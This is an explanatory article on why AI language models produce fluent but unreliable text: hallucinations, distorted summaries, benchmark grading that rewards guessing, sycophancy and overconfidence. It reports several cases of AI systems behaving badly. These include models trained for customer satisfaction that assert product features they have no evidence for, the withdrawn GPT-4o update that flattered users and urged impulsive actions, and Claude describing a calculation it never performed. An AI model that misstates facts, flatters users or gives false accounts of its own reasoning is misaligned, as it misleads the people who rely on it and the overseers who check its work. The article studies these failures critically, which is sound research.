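# How fluent but unreliable AI text distorts research, education and policy

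## What it means for a fluent text to be unreliable

A large language model, or model for short, is a computer system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Most people use models through an assistant, which may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or a search tool that answers in full sentences instead of listing links. Students use assistants to write essays, researchers to summarise papers, and officials to draft policy. Their text is nearly always grammatical, well organised and confident in tone. Much of it is right, but the wrong parts usually read just like the rest. A model can therefore be an unreliable source even when most of its sentences are true, because the reader has no easy way to tell which ones are.

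### How a model learns to write

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, they have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model gives each possible token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* shrinks. Software then adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends only on the text, whether or not it is true. If the collection contains the myth "We use only ten per cent of our brains", the model lowers its penalty by giving "ten" a high probability.

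Language models learn correct answers indirectly, because on well-documented subjects people write the correct answer more often than any one wrong answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call models "incidental truth tellers" for this reason. They argue that models do well on questions with one clear answer that appears often in the training text, and worse where the answer is rare, disputed or recent.

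The second stage is preference training. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Raters mark down falsehoods that they recognise, so this stage removes some errors. But raters cannot judge beyond what they know, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*. An answer therefore loses no marks for an invented statistic that no rater recognises as invented. Raters can always judge whether an answer sounds helpful and competent, and Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that they favour assertive answers and answers that agree with their own views.

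Developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, where wrong answers score lower than right ones. Few sentences in a literature review or government paper can be checked this way.

### Five ways a text can go wrong

An invented study can help distinguish the failures. Eighty-four patients at one clinic, all over 65 with mild insomnia, took part in a trial. Half of them walked for thirty minutes every evening for eight weeks, and on average the walkers fell asleep eleven minutes sooner than the other half. The researchers concluded that evening walks "may help some older adults with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner". They also reported that nine walkers had dropped out with knee pain. A student later asks an AI assistant what research has found about evening walks and sleep.

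| Failure | What the assistant writes | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "A follow-up with 600 patients confirmed the effect." (There was no follow-up.) | Searching for the follow-up |
| Real source, wrong claim | "The trial found that evening walks lower blood pressure." (Nobody measured it.) | Opening the study |
| Overgeneralisation | "Evening walks may help people fall asleep sooner." | Comparing the sentence with who took part |
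| Lost hedges | "Evening walks help older adults with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner." | Noticing that "may" and "some" have gone |
| Selective omission | "The walkers fell asleep eleven minutes sooner on average." | Reading the whole study for what the answer leaves out |

The imaginary follow-up is a hallucination, the usual name for a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. It is also a fabrication, since what it describes does not exist. The blood-pressure sentence is a hallucination with a genuine reference attached, which makes it harder to spot because the link works. Wachter and colleagues report a case from December 2023, when they asked Microsoft's Bing assistant why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the assistant described a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times*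 article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

The last three rows are distortions, which retell a real source but change its conclusion. An overgeneralisation widens the conclusion beyond the people, time or conditions the source covered. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty or sets a limit, and dropping it presents a possibility as a fact. An omission can mislead even if every word in the text is true. A checker who only confirms that each reference exists will catch the invented follow-up and pass everything else in the table.

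A sentence that distorts its source may still be true. Evening walks may help everyone, even though the trial gives no grounds for thinking so. A summary that accurately reports a bad study can also be false. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, separately from truth.

None of this is disinformation, which requires intent. The European Union's definition, which Wachter and colleagues quote, covers misleading content spread "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain". A person can use a model to produce disinformation, but the intention is then that person's. In the student's case nobody meant to deceive anyone, so remedies aimed at stopping deceivers don't apply.

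### Why fluent text earns trust

The risk in all five cases is epistemic, meaning that it affects what people believe and how well their beliefs are supported. A student who reads about the follow-up becomes more confident than the evidence allows. If evening walks turn out to help everybody, the student will have been right by luck and could not have told a doubter why. Wachter and colleagues distinguish this immediate harm of being misinformed from the slower, collective erosion of shared knowledge and of the habits by which people test claims. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that subtle errors and oversimplifications in a confident tone are more dangerous than glaring hallucinations because they convince experts as well as novices. This is an argument about likely effects, which they did not measure.

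Readers can rarely check what they read, so they look for signs of care. This is reasonable when the author is human. Someone who gives a study's sample size, date and correctly formatted reference has usually consulted the study, because inventing those details convincingly takes nearly as much work as looking them up and risks disgrace.

How much such a sign is worth depends on how much more often careful writers produce it than careless ones. Suppose that 90% of careful writers and 30% of careless ones hand in polished, well-referenced text, and that half of all writers are careful. Polish then raises the probability that a given writer took care from 50% to 75%. Now give the careless writers a model, so that 90% of them produce polished text too. The probability stays at 50%, and polish has become worthless as evidence, although the text looks exactly as good as before. (The numbers are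 invented, but the result holds whenever the two rates become equal.)

Checking a text has not become easier at the same pace as producing one. To find out whether an output is right, someone still needs the time, skill and money to open the study it cites and understand it.

Less is known than people often assume about how strongly a fluent, confident style still makes readers trust a text. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone make hallucinations credible, but calls this speculative until it is tested. Wachter and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which fast, confident speech was more persuasive, but they too ask for more research before the finding is applied to models.

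### Is it bullshit?

Two groups of philosophers and lawyers have tried to name what is wrong with such text. The better-known name is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used as a technical term. A bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of it in order to hide it. What the bullshitter says may well be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's point that such a speaker need not deceive anyone about the facts, but does deceive them about what he is up to.

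In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that a model is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions it can't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which is to produce convincing text. They are much more tentative about hard bullshit, because it depends on whether one can ascribe intentions to a program at all. They also dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a faulty perception, when the same process produces both true and false sentences.

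In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) gives two reasons not to call ChatGPT's output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. First, Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and the concept loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to their truth but is not bullshitting. Second, a thing can track the truth without understanding it. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

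Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipated part of this, since they accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. So the two sides mostly disagree about what "indifferent" means. If it means having no aim of telling the truth, a model is indifferent, but so is a compass, and the label does not help a reader decide how far to rely on either. If it means that the output does not vary with what is true, or with what the model has stored about what is true, researchers can test the claim.

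### Signals of truth inside the model

Several groups have looked inside models for such a connection. A common method is to run many true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through a model, record the numbers it computes along the way, and look for a direction in that space of numbers that separates the true statements from the false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, reported such directions and found that they were more general in larger models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same direction before and after the later stages of training, which counts against the idea that those stages erase it.

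*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a circuit in Claude that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name, such as basketball player Michael Jordan, activates another signal that switches the circuit off. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers forced the familiarity signal on, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The circuit can also be wrongly switched off without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

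This is evidence against total indifference to truth, but weaker evidence that models represent truth as such. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two small open models and sorted the wrong answers by whether the model had relied on a strong association with the subject. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an error of association, because Obama and Chicago are so often mentioned together. The researchers then tried to detect errors from the models' internal signals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors for one of the models scored about 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors with one. In these signals, a strong false association looks like recall of a fact. Such errors were also more common for famous subjects, which are presumably what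 people ask about most.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions were reliable mainly for simple recall. They failed when a statement took several steps to assess, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that internal signals added little to an error detector that already used everything in the model's output. The gain was 0.004 on the same scale for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice.

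A signal inside the model also has to shape the text to help the reader. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Machine Bullshit*. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement when asked a multiple-choice question and whether it then asserts the statement to a user. An index of 0 means the assertions follow the internal estimate exactly or, like a consistent liar's, invert it exactly. An index of 1 means the two are unrelated. They ran the test in a simulated shop, where an assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature.

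Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after preference training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a given feature, the share of answers asserting that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models' internal estimates seem to have stayed largely intact, but an index of how weakly their claims tracked those estimates rose by 0.285. The estimated harm of selective omission to customers' decisions also nearly doubled.

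These models were small and deliberately trained to please a customer immediately, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's commercial assistants. The pattern is still relevant to the philosophical dispute, because it shows that indifference to truth, in the testable sense, comes in degrees and that training can increase it. The index rose by 0.285 on a scale that ends at 1, so it started no higher than 0.715, and the models were not wholly indifferent to begin with. Calling all model output bullshit hides these differences in degree, though the word fits some cases very well. When Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that Anthropic could find no trace of inside the model, and the company itself called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

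### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues avoid the question of what goes on inside a model by putting the fault with the company that provides it. They define careless speech as text that answers a factual prompt, that an ordinary user would take as authoritative, and that has at least one of seven defects:

- factual errors or inventions
- sources from only one viewpoint
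- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references not based on the text they cite
- inaccurate summaries

They think "bullshit" fits a model with no further training or safeguards, but not a commercial one, because developers impose some constraints that favour truth. In their view, commercial models still lack a requirement that truth override the other goals.

The definition covers every row of the table above, including the omission, which a test for false statements would miss. It also covers much harmless text. Wachter and colleagues count "What is the best way to cook a steak?" as a factual prompt, so even a correct answer is careless speech if it lacks references. They accept that observers can reasonably disagree about particular cases. The concept is therefore useful for describing a risk, but it would be poorly suited to counting errors.

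They propose a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. In their reading of EU law in 2024, only certain sectors and professions had a duty to tell the truth, and the liability rules then under negotiation required concrete damage, which a subtle error rarely causes. Their most promising precedent was a 2013 German ruling against Google, whose autocomplete had added "fraud" and "Scientology" to a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice held that users expect such suggestions to have some basis, even though the suggestions only reflect what other people have searched for. But the case depended on damage to a reputation, and Google had to act only once it knew of the problem.

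The proposed duty concerns procedure. Providers would have to align models with reliable and varied sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public, with no single body deciding what is true. Despite the article's title, they would not be answerable for each false sentence. The University of Oxford (2024), announcing the work, added that providers should be open about training data and build fact checks and confidence scores into outputs. A regulator could check most of this, but that would not show whether subtle errors had become less common, and Wachter and colleagues themselves describe the harms as hard to measure.

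### Models as translators of supplied text

A year earlier, Mittelstadt and the same two colleagues had given scientists simpler advice, which was to stop asking models for facts and use them only to change the form of material that the scientists supply. For example, a model could turn notes into prose, data into code for a graph, or a technical text into plain language. They call this "zero-shot translation", where "zero-shot" means that nobody has trained the model specially for the material.

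Their example is a summary of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Without a source, ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent. When they gave it a vetted list of facts from the British data protection regulator, it correctly presented consent as one of several legal grounds. A user who supplies the source can also compare the two texts line by line, which makes verification much easier.

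One pair of prompts is only an illustration, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that false information still appears, for example as calls to functions that do not exist when a model writes code for an obscure software library. Supplying the text removes the main occasion for fabrication, which is missing information that the model would otherwise make up. It does much less about distortion, since a model can overgeneralise, drop a hedge or leave something out even when it has the source. Only testing can show whether a model given the walking trial will keep the "may", the age limit and the nine people with bad knees. Researchers who compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their sources found many that went further than the research did.

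## Why models guess: tests and training that reward confident answers

Much fabrication would disappear if models answered "I don't know" when they lacked a fact. In May 2025 researchers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

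*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two steps why models give confident wrong answers. Training a model to predict text produces errors about rare facts, even if the training text is accurate. The tests on which developers compete then reward the model for guessing when it could have answered "I don't know".

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model must make certain errors if it does well at the first stage of training, where the goal is to give each piece of text roughly the probability it has in the language at large. A program could avoid all falsehoods by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting true documents from memory, but it would not achieve that goal.

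Their proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements. Half are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile. Take the probability that the model gives to each statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then obeys this rule:

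error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

Sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each implies false output. If a false statement is sorted as true, the model gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If a true statement falls below the threshold, real text contains statements that the model treats as unlikely. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as real text does, and because errors far outnumber valid statements, most of that probability goes to errors. The formula has a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the statements being sorted.

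If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and we ignore "I don't know" as an answer, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information about which is right, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the pile. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

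Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such cases should occur using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 birthday notices include 200 about people who appear in no other notice. Then the chance that the next notice concerns somebody new is about 20%. By the same logic, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others the model has never read. The claim is not that the model forgets what it has read only once, though people sometimes read it that way.

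The 20% figure is the limit for very large training sets. The full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, and a small term for the number of possible wrong answers. With a million examples, a calibrated model must err on at least about 8% of birthdays; with ten billion, the minimum is about 19%.

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler version without questions or abstention (refusing to answer or saying "I don't know"). Neither version depends on how the model works internally. But rare facts do not explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt contained the word. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

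The theory also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier version, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents contains. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all the training text is valid. Kalai and colleagues reply that real text contains falsehoods, which would only add to the errors. That seems right, so the theorem gives a minimum for one kind of error and does not predict a model's total.

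The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Later training could move a model some way toward this behavior, so why finished assistants still hallucinate needs a separate explanation.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

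Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and public rankings report the scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance scores more on average than "I don't know". As a result, a model that always guesses scores higher on average than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

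Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine work this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to mark answers from 1 to 10. Its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose confidence is *c* then earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which simplifies to (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*, so the best strategy is to do exactly what the instruction says. Here is what happens to the model with 60% confidence:

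| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for the third row, but their own formula gives 3.)

Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Researchers have also built hallucination tests with such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a model that does well on one hallucination test but loses points on nine others still looks worse overall. They also want the confidence threshold stated openly, so that developers don't have to choose one level of caution for all purposes. The same model could then answer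 a question when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9, and an auditor could check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises.

### Objections, and some tests of the idea

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". That matters little for the first step, which is a theorem. The second step assumes that developers train models towards benchmark scores or something very like them. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy for a model facing such a test, but they did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results.

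Others have come close to doing so. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, from slightly earlier in 2025, found that training a model with rewards for correctness alone made its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Adding a reward for stating confidence that matched the outcome improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *TruthRL*, from later that year, reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations when the training reward distinguished abstentions from errors than when it did not. These experiments support the idea that rewards can encourage guessing, but they changed only the training rewards and not public benchmarks, so they cannot show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from competition over rankings.

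Users also differ in how often they want a model to decline to answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a model should decline every question on which it is 85% confident, which would withhold many correct answers. That might be acceptable to someone asking about a drug dose but not to someone doing a crossword. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the likely harm, which varies by user and task, and they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but known in advance.

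Access to a search engine reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for guessing.

A more serious limit, at least for research and policy writing, is that the scheme recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues themselves call a "false trichotomy". A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. The theory also explains fabrications better than distortions. This kind of grading could discourage a model from inventing the 600-patient follow-up to the evening-walks trial. It applies much less to a summary that turns "may help some older adults" into "helps older adults", since the model had the right information and no reason to abstain.

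### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that does give abstention some value. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. In October 2026 the company updated the test, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones.

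The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are false, although the name suggests the latter.

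Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table compares three of these models with Claude Fable 5.2, which has the test's highest accuracy and net score. Some of the figures come directly from Artificial Analysis and the rest are calculated from its net scores, so rounding affects the totals.

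| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of right-or-wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable has the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest hallucination rate. It misses only 21 questions in 100, but it answers 12 of those wrongly instead of declining to answer. Opus has a lower hallucination rate, yet it gives more wrong answers than Fable, both in total and as a share of the answers it gives. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer.

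The rate can get worse as a model learns. Fable now has 12 wrong answers out of 21 misses, a rate of 57%. If it learned one fact on which it now abstains, it would have 12 wrong answers out of 20 misses, and its rate would rise to 60%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, the best possible. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the company's list, at 8%.

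The hallucination rate shows how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly, and it differs widely between companies. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable in accuracy in November but had a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Google's models answer somewhat fewer questions correctly but decline to answer far more often. Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, also seem to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

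These habits can change quickly. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported an 88% rate for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro, although that model got 54% of the questions right. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Those figures come from the older set of questions, but GPT-6 Astra's rate on the new set was almost the same, at 50%, so the change of questions probably explains little of the fall. Two months later the rate was back up to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can evidently make a model guess much less, but the test results do not show how OpenAI or Google did it, or whether new grading played a part.

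Rankings have begun to take abstention into account. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. Two thirds of that share is still based on plain accuracy, which rewards guessing, and one third on avoiding hallucination. The company also runs a test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Both changes fall short of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because neither puts a stated threshold into the questions.

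### Answers that people prefer

Benchmarks push models to guess, and so does preference training, in which people's ratings shape the answers. A rater who does not know Kalai's birthday will often find "15 June" more helpful than "I don't know".

Raters can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed collections of human ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Some of the time, both the raters and the models trained to predict their ratings preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

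The evidence on completeness is less direct. In *A Long Way to Go*, published the same year, Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training in their experiments. A longer answer often looks more complete, but it can also contain more errors.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues on reward models, which predict raters' preferences. These models often scored confident answers higher whether or not the answers were correct. A model trained on such scores learns to sound sure. Some researchers also suspect that preference training encourages summaries that claim more than their sources do.

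On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

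Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The episode shows that a model can do well with users and on standard tests while becoming a worse adviser. It does not prove that the thumbs ratings were to blame, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

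Liang and colleagues' simulated shop experiment, described earlier, isolates the cause better because it compared the same models before and after preference training. When the researchers also asked models to reason step by step before answering, the models produced more empty rhetoric and more statements that were true but misleading, so extra reasoning does not reliably fix a model trained with the wrong incentive.

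### How sure models are of their own answers

The remedy of confidence thresholds depends on a model's ability to estimate its own chance of being right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from American law school entrance exams. They asked each model to state the probability that its answer was correct. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

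A nine-point gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose a test sets the confidence threshold at 0.85. A model that is 88% confident will answer, since its expected score is 0.2 points. If it is right only 79% of the time, it will lose 0.4 points on average.

The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, which the average obscures. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and current age and had them predict the age at which the person would die. The models also had to state the probability that the prediction would be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probabilities. On the hardest version, within one year, the models stated an average confidence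 of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better at this task. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of success was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, with about 80% confidence and a 53% chance of success. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The reasoning models' results suggest that newer systems could be better calibrated, at least on problems where they can calculate the odds.

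Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues investigated where the overconfidence comes from. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families whose developers had released versions from before and after the second stage of training. They gave each version multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format, with separate turns for user and assistant, widened it by another 2.7 points. With both changes, the gap in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, grew from 6 points to 42. The comparison covers the whole second stage, so it cannot show how much preference training contributed to the wider gap.

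They then presented the same answer to the same question either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models gave higher ratings when the answer was presented as their own. The difference averaged 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale of phrases between "very low" and "very high". It varied widely between models. On the scale of phrases, it was under 3 points for the larger Llama model and 46 for the larger Qwen model.

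The researchers had inserted every option in turn, including the wrong ones, so the models' extra confidence came from the answer's position in the conversation, not from having worked it out. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident in answers that came from the user, but its effect in this test was clearly weaker.

Readers who doubt an answer often ask the assistant whether it is sure, right after the assistant has given the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's suggestion instead narrowed the gap between the models' confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how they asked, with no further training. A reader could try this by pasting the answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion, but the experiments used open models of modest size, and the effect may be smaller in large commercial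 models.

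## How summaries overstate studies: a test of 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often ten models widened the conclusions of the papers they summarised. Most of the models did, and the three that the researchers compared with expert human writers did this much more often than the experts.

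### How the test worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts. Half came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four journals that cover several sciences, including *Nature* and *Science*. The ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts. Four of the models were already popular when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer models in March 2025.

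Three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. Medical experts had summarised the same articles for other experts in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of new research, so the models' summaries could be compared with human ones.

The researchers tried three prompts. One asked only for a summary. Another added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved models' accuracy in earlier research. The third told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

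Two researchers then sorted the human-written and model-written texts by whether their conclusions were restricted or generalised. A third, who did not know where each text came from, sorted 100 texts and mostly agreed with them.

### Three ways to widen a conclusion

A text counted as generalised if it put a result in at least one of three forms:

- a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
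- the present tense, which carries a finding beyond the people studied and into the here and now
- a recommendation about what people should do

The pairs below come from the paper, with some technical wording simplified.

| Shift | The abstract | The model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. (LLaMA 3.3) |
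| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Description to recommendation | The findings have "immediate implications for government communicators". | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". (Claude 2) |

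One trial tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Its authors concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, whether or not patients also took metformin or basal insulin, and that the drug did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. It left out the doses, the placebo, the lack of effect on body mass index and the length of the trial, so a doctor who read only the summary would not know that the evidence covered just six months. The summary also added the word "safe", although the authors' conclusion did not mention safety.

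Many of the claims that went beyond a study's scope still contained a hedge such as "suggests" or "may", so cautious wording does not show that a summary has stayed within that scope.

### From 20 abstracts to 65 summaries

The results for ChatGPT-4o show how the count works. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalised conclusions. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the summaries had them. The model had widened 48 restricted conclusions and narrowed 3 generalised ones, a net excess of 45.

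| | Restricted summary | Generalised summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted abstract | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Generalised abstract | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 100 abstracts, 80 made restricted claims that a summary could widen, and ChatGPT-4o widened the claims in 60% of those 80. The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Those percentages are shares of all 100 abstracts, including the 20 with no restricted claims to widen.

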